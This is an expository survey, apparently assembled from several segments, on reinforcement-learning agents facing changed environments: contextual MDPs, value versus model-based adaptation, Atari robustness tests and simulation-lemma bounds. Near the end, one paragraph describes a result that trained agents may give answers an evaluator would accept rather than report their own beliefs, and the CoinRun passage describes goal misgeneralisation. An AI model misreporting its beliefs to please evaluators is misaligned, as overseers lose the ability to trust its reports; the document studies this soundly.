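These figures can't show which kind of change reduced performance. On the smallest grid, the four stronger models' successful runs averaged 23 to 43 steps, so they would typically have ended before the first drift at step 100. The game's log can also include notice of a shift in the environment, which makes that part of the test easier than it would be if the change were undisclosed. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested factors separately, but with only five games per setting.

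### Abrupt, gradual and recurring changes

*Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes change with hidden factors that vary over time, each affecting only some state variables. Change is gradual when a factor moves smoothly and abrupt when it jumps between constant values, and either kind can happen within a task or between tasks. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions, a learner can find out which state variables the changes affect without observing the factors. It extends *AdaRL* (2021), which treats separately which factors changed, where they act and how they changed, but keeps the factors constant within each environment.

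In their model, a hidden factor can weaken or switch off an existing dependence, but it can't add a new one. If the chest now opened only at night, the time of day would become a fourth parent, and the chest's table would grow from 8 numbers to 16. No adjustment of the original 8 could represent the new rule. Perry and colleagues also assume that each variable keeps the same direct causes.

A gradual change in P can cause an abrupt change in the best action. If p for the robot's door starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.01 a day, pushing remains the best action for fifty days. On the fifty-first day, p falls to 0.29, below the threshold of 0.299, and the detour becomes better.

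Whether a change alters which action is best matters more to the policy than how large the change is. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, varied the mass and length of a pole that an agent balances on a cart. Both affect the motion, but the best policy was always to move the cart in the direction the pole was falling.

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls conditions overlapping if one policy can do well in all of them without information about which one applies. Changes in mass or gravity often produce overlapping conditions. Reversing the controls does not, because the command that moved an arm left now moves it right, and a compromise between the two commands leaves the arm where it is. For the robot, doors with p = 0.8 and p = 0.4 overlap, since pushing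 is best for both. A door with p = 0.8 and a locked door don't overlap, because always pushing gets no reward at the locked door, and always taking the detour gets 0.166 less than pushing at the p = 0.8 door.

Some changes recur. For example, a package server may be slow every weekday morning and fast every evening. An agent that keeps its morning estimates can reuse them the next weekday, whereas one that overwrites old estimates has to relearn the server's speed twice a day.

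### Changes caused by the agent's own deployment

When other people or programs change their behaviour, P changes even if every physical object stays the same. Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, split each transition into two stages. The learner's action a leads to an intermediate state s̃, and the other agent then chooses an action u. For a finite set of states, the transition function that the learner experiences is

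```
P_κ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_s̃ P_L(s̃ | s, a) Σ_u ψ(u | s̃; κ) P_O(s′ | s̃, u)
```

P_L and P_O describe the physical effects of the two agents' actions, ψ is the other agent's policy, and the parameter κ stands for that agent's habits. Suppose a doorman opens the door for 80% of the robot's knocks. If he becomes less helpful, κ changes and p falls, even though the door itself has not changed.

Shi and colleagues treat κ as independent of what the learner does. But the doorman may have become less helpful because the robot knocks all day. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call this endogenous non-stationarity, meaning that other agents adapt to a deployed policy and thereby change the transitions or rewards. They list three ways this happens: people change their behaviour, institutions change their rules, and other algorithms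 retrain.

A shared resource can produce a similar effect before anybody adapts. Suppose the package server can fill 80 requests a minute and receives 100, made up of 80 new ones and 20 retries from the previous minute. Each request succeeds with probability 0.8, so retrying is the best policy. A company then deploys more copies of the agent, which add 8 new requests a minute. The server is already at capacity, so the total grows by 8 every minute. After 21 minutes it has reached 268, and the probability of success has fallen to 80/268, just below 0.299, so building from source is now the better choice. The copies changed P by all following the policy that was best under the old P. The server's operator may then respond by blocking accounts that retry, which changes P again.

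Trivedi and colleagues make the stronger claim that this type of optimisation undermines itself, because the harder an agent exploits a regularity, the faster others adapt to remove it. This is plausible when the agent's success harms those others, as in the paper's invented case of reservation systems that make phantom bookings until restaurants respond by overbooking. It is less convincing when they benefit. The operator of a busy server might buy a larger one, and coworkers who like an agent's work may organise their files to make its job easier. The paper argues a position using examples from several fields, so it supports the existence of the effect better than it supports a general law about its direction.

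### Adding the context to the state

Whatever its cause, a change in P can be described as a change in a hidden context. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, define a contextual MDP as a set of contexts C, a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a function that assigns an MDP to each context c:

```
M(c) = (S, A, P_c, R_c, start_c)
```

All the MDPs share the same states and actions, but the transition probabilities, rewards and starting states may differ. Hallak and colleagues focus on hidden contexts that stay fixed for a whole episode. One of their examples is a website that has no data on a visitor's age or gender but records which pages the visitor opens.

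Doshi-Velez and Konidaris use hidden parameters θ instead of a list of contexts. For example, an agent that swings a series of bats doesn't know the next bat's weight or length, but a few such numbers determine how the bat will move. In their hidden-parameter MDP, θ is drawn from a prior, P_Θ, at the start of each task. The model also assumes that the agent knows when it gets a new bat, so it doesn't cover undisclosed changes.

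Other models let the context change. In *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022), the context follows its own Markov process, so the next context depends only on the present one. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), the hidden parameter can change during an episode in response to the state and both agents' actions, so the model can represent a partner who reacts to what the learner does.

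A moving context gives a simple way to turn a changing environment into a stationary one. Let the full state be the pair (s, c), and let K(c′ | c) be the probability that context c′ follows context c. The transition function for the pairs is then

```
P⁺((s′, c′) | (s, c), a) = P_c(s′ | s, a) · K(c′ | c)
```

P_c changes whenever the context c changes, but P⁺ stays fixed because it represents a change of context as an ordinary state transition. Since the agent doesn't observe c, the result is a stationary POMDP, and the agent has to infer the context from events such as failed pushes.

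Suppose that at each step somebody locks an unlocked door with probability 0.01 and unlocks a locked one with probability 0.09. In the long run the door is locked 10% of the time. If the robot knows that the door is locked now, the probability that it is locked n steps later is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.41 after ten steps and 0.21 after twenty. K therefore determines how quickly evidence about the door goes out of date, which would never happen if the context were fixed.

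Hallak and colleagues object to this construction for fixed contexts. Adding a context with two values doubles the number of states and quadruples the size of the full transition table, and half of the new table is zeros because the context never changes. They prefer two separate tables. They also don't assume a probability distribution over contexts, as a POMDP normally does. Instead, they allow an adversary to choose the context. The drawback is that in every new episode, until the agent identifies the context, it does worse than an agent that knew the context from the start.

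The stationary POMDP also needs a fixed K. If the person who locks the door changes their habits, K changes, and the modeller has to add another hidden variable to account for it.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the prior include the context that actually arises. Suppose the robot's model allows only two permanent conditions, a good door with p = 0.8 and a locked one with p = 0, but the real door has rusted and opens with p = 0.1. A push eventually succeeds. Since a locked door never opens, the robot's belief that the door is good jumps to 1, and no later failure can lower it. From then on, the robot pushes the door in every task and gets a value of 0.526, although the detour would give 0.81.

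A broader prior solves this case. If the robot had started with every p between 0 and 1 equally likely, one success and nine failures would give it an estimate of 0.17. But that prior still represents uncertainty only about the door. If the floor of room D2 collapses, the robot's model can't account for the detour no longer reaching the goal, because the detour works in every context the model includes.

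## What a trained policy keeps of the environment's regularities

The trained robot does not store p, the probability that the door opens, but an observer can still infer something about p from it. Someone who watches an optimal robot push the door every time can conclude only that p is above 0.299. Someone who can also read its action value of 0.976, and who knows the discount factor, can solve the Bellman equation for p and get 0.8. The robot has no procedure for doing this. How it responds to a changed door depends on which quantities it stores and what it can calculate from them.

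### Values, visits and transitions

Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, keeps one number, Q(s, a), for each state and action. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, the method moves that number part of the way towards a new estimate. The learning rate, α, sets how far:

```
Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]
```

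The successor representation stores where a policy leads instead of what it earns. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, which credits the idea to Dayan, defines it as the expected discounted number of visits to each state s′, starting from s:

```
M(s, s′) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · 1(s_t = s′) | s_0 = s ]
```

The value of s is the sum of these visits, each multiplied by the reward at the state visited. The robot's rewards are for arriving somewhere, so for the robot it is simpler to count discounted arrivals after each first action:

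| First action at A | Back at A | D1 | D2 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| try the door | 0.244 | 0 | 0 | 0.976 |
| take the detour | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

With a reward of 1 at the goal, the last column gives the familiar values. Suppose somebody leaves a parcel worth 0.3 in room D2 and tells the robot. The detour is now worth 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.08, so the robot takes it on the next run. A Q-learner would have to walk the detour to discover this, and it has no reason to do so while the door looks better. *Reward Bases* points out that, in general, recomputing values after any change in rewards is trivial with a stored matrix of visits. But the recomputed values are still those of the old policy, and the new rewards may call for a route that policy never took.

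A model-based learner stores estimates of P and R themselves, such as "at A, the door opens with probability 0.8", and calculates values from them by planning.

### When the door stops opening

Suppose the door jams for good. The robot is a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1, and its estimate for the door is 0.976. A failed push yields no reward and leaves the robot at A, where the best action still appears to be the door. The new estimate is therefore 0.9 times the old one, and the robot moves a tenth of the way towards it:

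```
Q ← Q + 0.1 (0.9 Q − Q) = 0.99 Q
```

Each failure lowers the estimate by 1%. After 18 failures it is 0.814, and after 19 it is 0.806, below the detour's 0.81. If all 19 failures happen in a single run, the robot then takes the detour and reaches the goal on step 22, for a discounted reward of 0.109.

Learning is this slow because the target for each failed push depends on the robot's own outdated value for A. That value is still nearly as high as before, because it includes the expected reward from pushing again. If every failed push ended the episode, the target would be zero and two failures would be enough.

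The successor representation adapts no faster than the action value. With the same learning rate, its entry for reaching the goal through the door also shrinks by 1% per failure, because both depend on p in the same way.

If someone corrects a planner's model to p = 0, the planner switches to the detour immediately, because it calculates that one more push followed by the detour is worth 0.729, less than taking the detour now. If nobody updates the model, the planner has to correct it from its own failures, and its speed depends on how it estimates p. If each failure moves the estimate a tenth of the way to zero, the estimate falls below 0.299 after 10 failures. If the planner averages over its whole history, say 80 successes in 100 pushes before the change, that takes 168 failures.

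| What the robot relies on | Failures before it takes the detour |
|---|---|
| a frozen policy | never switches |
| action values, learning rate 0.1 | 19 |
| successor representation, learning rate 0.1 | 19 |
| transition model, learning rate 0.1 | 10 |
| transition model, average of all pushes | 168 |
| transition model that somebody corrects | 0 |

A model of the environment doesn't guarantee fast adaptation, but its main advantage is that the agent can correct it once and use the correction in every calculation it affects. If the best routes from a hundred rooms go through a door that has jammed, a planner that discovers the jam from one room can recompute the values for all of them. A Q-learner has a separate outdated value for each room and has to correct them through further experience.

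### Revaluation experiments with people

Psychologists have used the same differences to study what people store. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task in which participants first see two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a reward. For example, the sequence 1, 3, 5 might earn 10 points, and the sequence 2, 4, 6 might earn 1 point. People should learn to prefer starting at stimulus 1.

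Participants then see only the later part of each sequence, starting from 3 or 4. In the reward revaluation condition, the order stays the same but the rewards are swapped, so 5 now gives 1 point and 6 gives 10. In the transition revaluation condition, 3 now leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5, while 5 and 6 keep their old rewards. In both conditions, 2 is now the better start. Finally, the experimenter asks participants which start they prefer, although they haven't seen either one since the change.

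Someone with only stored values would keep preferring 1 in both conditions, because nothing has updated the values of the starting stimuli. Someone who plans with a transition model would switch to 2 in both. Someone who uses a successor representation would switch to 2 after the rewards change, by combining the old expectation that 1 leads to 5 with the new reward at 5. After the transitions change, they would still expect 1 to lead to 5 and would wrongly keep preferring 1.

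*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that Momennejad and colleagues found this weakness in people, who had difficulty when the transitions changed. Particular difficulty with transitions is evidence against both pure planning and purely stored values, since each predicts the same result whether rewards or transitions change. It doesn't show that people rely on the successor representation alone, because a group of people who sometimes plan and sometimes use stored expectations would also do worse, on average, when transitions change.

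### Atari agents in easier games

It is harder to tell what a neural network has stored, but researchers can change its environment and observe the effect. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), using HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. It can stop all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, or remove the monkeys and coconuts that endanger the player in Kangaroo.

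Most of the variations make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. This matters because a lower score in a harder game might reflect only the difficulty.

Delfosse and colleagues tested six algorithms on 32 variations of 17 games. DQN, MDQN, C51 and i-DQN learn action values or the distribution of future rewards, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. Most of the agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games, and none kept learning during the tests. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of professional game testers, IMPALA's score fell by 0.5 and the other five algorithms' scores fell by between 1.0 and 1.4.

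For comparison, 128 people each played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes and then played one variation for 15 minutes. Average human scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the six algorithms, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. Some of the raw scores, before and after the change, were:

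| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the player turns red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway: the cars stop | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Pong: the opponent stops after each return | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
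| Kangaroo: no dangers | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

The comparison favours the people because they could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' policies were frozen. They had also already practised for at least 25 minutes, and since no group played the original game throughout, some of their improvement may be due to practice. Even after losing three quarters of its points in Breakout, IMPALA scored far more than the people did. However, many of the agents' scores fell to about the level of random play, which is a serious failure regardless of how well people play.

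The zeros in Kangaroo need a different explanation. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, trained PPO directly on the version without dangers, and it still scored 0, so it couldn't learn the easier game even from scratch, at least in 10 million frames. The 2025 paper notes that agents in Kangaroo prioritize fighting enemies over rescuing the young kangaroo, so removing the enemies probably removed most of their reward. PPO scored 18.1 on the Pong variation after training on it and −12.6 after training on the original game, so the variation was learnable but the original policy was wrong for it.

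None of these agents planned with a learned transition model, so the experiments don't show whether such a model would have helped.

### Changes of appearance and changes of dynamics

The recoloured games keep the original transition function and change only the observation function, so the network receives images unlike those it trained on. Designers can prevent this kind of failure by removing colour from the input. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, detect the objects on the screen and can replace each with a plain white box. In tests by Delfosse and colleagues, a PPO agent with this input scored 96 in Boxing both before and after the colour change, without having to learn to ignore colour.

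The boxes gave no such protection when the dynamics changed. When the cars in Freeway were stopped, the same type of agent fell from 33 points to 0. Blüml and colleagues conclude that policies in this game depend on predictable patterns of motion. ScoBots, which choose actions with decision trees based on object properties, improved from 30 to 41. But they scored 0 in Kangaroo with or without the dangers, so they aren't a general solution either.

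Pong shows more precisely which regularity a policy has used. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's. In the variation, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This breaks the correlation and should make the opponent easier to beat. But DQN and PPO lost by an average of 15 points, because they had been using the opponent's paddle to place their own.

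A standard way to inspect such networks is to map which parts of the screen influence the chosen action. In Pong, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent is playing sensibly. The maps show where the relevant information is but not how the network uses it, so only a change to the game exposed the agent's dependence on the opponent.

More exact information about the ball doesn't solve the problem. Blüml and colleagues trained agents with different inputs until they all won the original game 21–0. Against the opponent that stops, an agent that saw the screen with the background removed won by 20 points, while an agent that received a list of the objects' coordinates lost by 21. When the experimenters hid the opponent from the input, the agents with background-free images still won by 21, and the agent with coordinates again lost by almost 21. Both changes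 remove the same cue, although hiding the opponent changes the observations and stopping it changes the transitions.

Blüml and colleagues suggest that image-processing networks favour relations between nearby objects. This would explain the result in Pong, where the ball ends up next to the agent's own paddle, although they found no consistent benefit across games. The size of the failure also varies between studies. In theirs, the ordinary pixel-based agent lost to the stopped opponent by only about 4 points.

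### Is a shortcut an error?

If a policy that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent both win Pong 21–0, the highest possible score, the reward does not favor either during training. Delfosse and colleagues describe agents that follow the opponent as choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. Yet these agents made no mistake relative to the MDP they trained on, only relative to a wider set of games that the designers had in mind but left out of training.

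Some cues are worth using even though they might fail. A robot that always follows its lamp gets 0.959 while the lamp works, compared with 0.939 without a lamp, but only 0.878 if the lamp sticks on green. A robot that follows the lamp but gives up on a green-lit door after two failures gets 0.954 with a working lamp and 0.939 with one stuck on green. The second policy is worth about 0.005 less in the first case and 0.061 more in the second, so it is better on average if the probability of a stuck lamp is above roughly 7%. Training with a lamp that always works would still select the first policy, because it does slightly better under those conditions.

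Whether a shortcut is an error therefore depends on which changes are likely, and the training environment doesn't contain that information. The Pong agents' shortcut is harder to defend than the robot's, because the ball was always visible and relying on the opponent earned them no extra reward.

A policy can also fail without losing any skill. The classic case is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent should collect a coin. According to Delfosse and colleagues, Di Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that agents trained on this game learned to run to the end of the level instead. Procedural generation had made the training levels varied, but the coin was always at the end, so the two goals gave the same result. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agents still crossed the level competently but went to the wrong place. The Pong agents, by contrast, could no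 longer return the ball after their game changed.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for systems that answer questions. They consider agents that choose an optimal policy for every possible change in the environment. Even if all feedback in training is correct, no training method that depends only on behaviour can guarantee that such an agent reports its own beliefs. It may instead give the answers that a human evaluator would accept. An agent's ability to adapt optimally to every change therefore doesn't determine which goal it has learned.

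### What an agent must know to adapt

A policy that exploits a correlation can do well until the correlation breaks. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines what an agent must have learned if it does well after almost any change. The paper models the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on the environment.

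The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable's value in a way that does not depend on the other variables. Examples are forcing a lock shut or reversing the colours of a lamp. An intervention may happen only with some probability. The agent is told which intervention applies and chooses a policy for it.

For almost all tasks of this kind, they prove that an agent's optimal policies under all such interventions determine the complete causal network behind its utility, including the direction of every arrow. If the agent has small but nonzero regret, its policies determine an approximate network. The errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to calculate low-regret policies for known changes.

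The proof recovers the network by finding where the agent's decision switches. Suppose the robot chooses once, an unlocked door always opens, and a locked one means no reward. The detour is still worth 0.81. A researcher who doesn't know u, the probability that the door is unlocked, can find it by checking what the robot would do if the lock were forced shut with probability q, for different values of q. Pushing is worth (1 − q)u, so the robot should push as long as this is above 0.81. If it switches to the detour at q = 0.1, then u must be 0.81/0.9 = 0.9.

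Similar questions reveal the direction of causation. Suppose the lamp has always shown the lock's true condition. The observations would be the same whether the lock controls the lamp or the lamp's circuit controls the lock. The researcher tells the robot that somebody has forced the lamp to red. If the lock controls the lamp, the colour is no longer evidence about the lock, the door is still unlocked with probability 0.9, and the robot should push. If the lamp controls the lock, the door is locked and the robot should take the detour. A robot that has learned only the correlation can't be right in both cases. If it takes the detour when the lock controls the lamp, its regret is 0.09.

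The theorem is limited to "almost all" tasks because in some finely balanced ones, the best decision never depends on part of the network. For instance, a variable might affect only how much the outcomes vary and not their average.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision affects utility directly, not by changing the environment. This excludes ordinary MDPs, where actions change the state. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to MDPs, since this assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but they don't prove it. The theorem also requires low regret under interventions on every relevant variable, which is far more than any agent in the Atari experiments achieved. An agent that can handle only a few changes may need only part of the causal model.

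The theorem assumes the agent is told about the change, but its conclusion about what the agent must know also holds for undisclosed changes. Adapting to an unknown change is harder than adapting to a known one, so it requires at least the same knowledge. Knowledge that is enough for a known change may not be enough for an unknown one, however. A robot with a perfect causal model of the lamp and lock can calculate what to do if the lamp sticks, but it can't tell from the model alone that the lamp has stuck.

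### World models in agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents whose actions do change the state. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The environment is an MDP without rewards or a discount factor. It has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability.

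Any such agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

```
|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

For a door with P = 0.8 and an agent that always achieves the best possible success rate (δ = 0), the error bound is 0.18 for sequences of n = 11 subgoals and 0.057 for n = 101. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 takes sequences of more than 3,200 subgoals. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the bound at n = 101 is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might not have learned that the event can happen.

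The proof again relies on choices. Suppose the robot will push the door ten times and must first bet on whether it will open at most k times or more than k times. Each bet requires a different first action, so the robot's first move shows which outcome it considers more likely. With p = 0.8, it should bet on "more than 7" when k is 7, but on "at most 8" when k is 8. Those two choices put p between about 0.74 and 0.84, and more pushes narrow the range. The ordinary robot at A has only one goal, so its policy shows only that p is above 0.299.

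The result applies only to agents that plan ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate outcome of its next action can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

The experiment used agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. This suggests the result doesn't depend on perfect reliability, though an environment with 20 states is weak evidence about large ones. The theorem covers only visible states and deterministic policies. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond those conditions and to less general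 agents.

The phrase "contains a world model" is arguably too strong. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous and is used for anything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean only that somebody could reconstruct the transition probabilities by querying the policy. They say explicitly that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to plan. Similarly, the robot's stored 0.976 determines p, but the robot can't make use of p.

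The theorem is still much stronger than Conant and Ashby's "good regulator" theorem (1970), which people often cite for the claim that every good controller must model the system it controls. As Richens and colleagues point out, the older theorem shows only that the controller follows a deterministic policy, and a controller that always does the same thing would meet that condition.

The main limitation of the 2025 theorem for an agent facing a changed environment is that it assumes fixed transition probabilities and covers only new goals in the same environment. Richens and colleagues argue that competence in new environments requires strictly more knowledge, because transition probabilities generally don't determine which of two simultaneous events causes the other. A robot could predict the lamp and the lock perfectly and still not know what happens to the lock when somebody forces the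 lamp to red.

The extracted model can also be out of date. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure still works when the agent is competent only by the standards of its own model, but it then returns the probabilities the agent is acting on. If the door jammed overnight and the robot had not detected the change, the procedure would still return 0.8 in the morning.

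## How much an unchanged policy loses

In the earlier example, the robot's door rusts, so that it opens with probability 0.1 instead of 0.8, but the robot's policy stays the same and it keeps pushing. The policy is now worth 0.526 instead of 0.976, a loss of 0.449 when calculated from the unrounded values. An exact formula splits this loss into the damage the change does in one step and the number of times the policy encounters the change.

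### The loss, one push at a time

Suppose first that the door is rusty for a single push and then works as before. The push succeeds with probability 0.1. If it fails, the robot is back at A one step later, where the value is again 0.976. The value before the push is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.976 = 0.890, a loss of 0.0854.

If the door is also rusty for the second push, the robot loses another 0.0854, but only if it gets that far. The first push fails with probability 0.9 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the second rusty push costs 0.81 × 0.0854 = 0.069. Each further push costs 0.81 times as much as the one before:

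```
0.0854 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + ...) = 0.0854 × 5.26 = 0.449
```

The factor 5.26 is the expected discounted number of visits to A when the door is rusty. For any policy and any change in the transition function, the same reasoning gives

```
V_new(s) − V_old(s) = Σ_x d_new(x) · δ(x)

δ(x) = Σ_a π(a | x) Σ_s′ [P_new(s′ | x, a) − P_old(s′ | x, a)] · [R(x, a, s′) + γ V_old(s′)]
```

Here δ(x) is the one-step error in state x, measured with the old values, and d_new(x) is the expected discounted number of visits to x in the new environment, starting from s. The proof starts by subtracting the old Bellman equation from the new one, which shows that the difference in value at s is δ(s) plus γ times the average difference at the next state. Substituting the same expression at the next state and every state after it gives the sum.

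Textbooks use this identity to compare a true environment with an estimated one. The theory textbook *Reinforcement Learning* proves it in a few lines of matrix algebra, and the lecture notes *Approximate Planning* present it as a lemma about one policy in two MDPs. When a change is undisclosed, the old environment takes the place of the estimated one.

The identity explains why a jammed door is so much worse than a rusty one. When p falls from 0.1 to 0, the one-step error grows only from 0.085 to 0.098, but the discounted visits rise from 5.26 to 10. This last drop of 0.1 adds 0.526 to the robot's loss, more than the first seven such drops combined. If the floor of room D2 collapses, the robot loses nothing, because a policy that always pushes the door never visits D2.

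The formula also works with the two environments swapped. With the old door, the robot makes only 1.22 discounted visits to A, but the one-step error measured with the new values is 0.368, so the product is again 0.449. Both versions require one factor from the new environment.

### When the fall in value is also regret

A fall in value compares the policy with its own past. Regret compares it with the best policy for the environment as it is now, and the two can be very different:

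| New p | Value of always pushing | Fall from 0.976 | Best value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.870 | 0.106 | 0.870 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 0.803 | 0.172 | 0.81 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.449 | 0.81 | 0.284 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.976 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

At p = 0.4 the robot does worse than before, but pushing is still its best choice, so a perfectly informed robot would do no better. At p = 0 it pushes until its battery dies, and its regret equals the full value of the detour.

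Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, study the regret question for engineers who design a controller on an approximate model and run it on the real system. They trace work on it back to Fox, who approximated MDPs with a finite number of states. The usual analysis adds up three differences. For the rusty door, they are the change in the detour's value, the detour's old disadvantage against pushing, and the fall in the value of pushing:

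```
regret = (0.81 − 0.81) + (0.81 − 0.976) + (0.976 − 0.526) = 0.284
```

The middle term is never positive, because the robot's policy was the best one for the old door. Regret is therefore at most the sum of the other two terms, each of which is the change in one policy's value. *Approximate Planning* concludes that regret is at most twice the largest change in any policy's value.

The middle term is also a margin of safety. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that choosing the option with the highest predicted value still yields a best option if the true margin over the runner-up is more than twice the largest prediction error. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. At p = 0.4, the robot's old value for pushing is wrong by 0.106 and the detour trails by 0.060, but the robot still correctly chooses pushing because the error doesn't reverse the order.

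An unchanged policy can use memory. Pushing twice and then taking the detour is worth 0.970 with the old door, only 0.005 less than always pushing. With a jammed door it is worth 0.656, so its regret is 0.154 instead of 0.81. The robot hasn't learned anything about the change, but it pushes the jammed door only twice. Robust methods deliberately give up some value under the original transitions in this way to lose less if the transitions change.

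### The simulation lemma

To use the identity, somebody has to know the old values and the new visits. The simulation lemma replaces both with their worst possible values. Let ε be the largest amount of probability that the change moves from some next states to others, for any state and action. For the rusty door, ε = 0.7. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 on every step, so no state can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). Moving probability ε from the best outcome to the worst then costs at most ε/(1 − γ) in one step. The discounted visits to all states add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

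```
| V_new − V_old | ≤ ε / (1 − γ)²
```

For the rusty door, the bound is 0.7 / 0.01 = 70. Since no policy in this task can be worth more than 1, the bound says nothing. Writing both calculations as products shows where it goes wrong:

| Factor | Actual | In the lemma |
|---|---|---|
| probability moved from success to failure | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| cost of a failure compared with a success | 0.122 | 10 |
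| discounted visits to the changed door | 5.26 | 10 |
| product | 0.449 | 70 |

Most of the excess comes from the second row. A failed push loses little reward because the robot can try again, while the lemma allows for a failure that loses a reward of 1 on every future step. A designer who knows that a run can earn at most 1 in total can reduce the bound to 7. One who also knows the old values can replace the 10 in the second row with 0.122, which reduces the bound to 0.854. The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) prove the general form of this last bound. It is still almost twice the actual loss, but it no longer exceeds the most the robot could lose.

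Many papers define the reward as a function of the state and action, then bound the reward and transition errors separately. For the rusty door, this gives 7 + 63, the same total. Papers still use this form of the lemma, including *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026).

Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced the simulation lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for agents that explore an unknown environment and build a model from their experience. They used it to determine how accurate the model must be before a plan based on it is reliable. Their version requires every transition probability and expected reward in the model to be within α of the true value. For N states, T steps and a total reward of at most G, an α of the order of (η / (N T G))² guarantees that the value of every policy in the model is within η of its true value.

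The proof divides the possible paths into two groups. Paths that include a very improbable transition contribute little to the value, even if the model is badly wrong about them. On all other paths, an error of α is small relative to the probability it affects, so the combined error stays small even after T transitions. This requires a very accurate model, since ten times as many states require probabilities a hundred times as accurate.

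Measuring a change by the probability it moves also ignores how far the probability moves, which matters when states are quantities. Suppose demand at a shop is always exactly one unit higher than the model predicts. The predicted and actual distributions don't overlap, so ε = 1, just as it would if demand were a million units higher. *Model approximation* bounds the regret of a stock-ordering policy by the distance demand has moved, multiplied by a factor that depends on the costs and the discount. This bound is only useful if similar stock levels have similar values, as they do in the shop. A similar bound wouldn't help with guessing a password, where a guess with one wrong character is worth nothing.

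When costs have no upper limit, the maximum difference in cost between two policies over all states can be infinite. In an example from Bozkurt and colleagues, a controller's cost grows with the square of the distance from a target. Two controllers can perform almost equally well near the target and still differ by an unlimited amount far away. Bozkurt and colleagues divide the difference at each state by a weight that grows with the distance, which gives a finite bound for the states that matter in practice.

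### The tightest general bound

The lemma's bound is loose even for the worst possible environment. If a change moves 1% of the probability at every step, the standard argument bounds the difference between the two environments' state distributions at 1% after one step, 2% after two and 200% after two hundred, even though two distributions can't differ by more than 100%.

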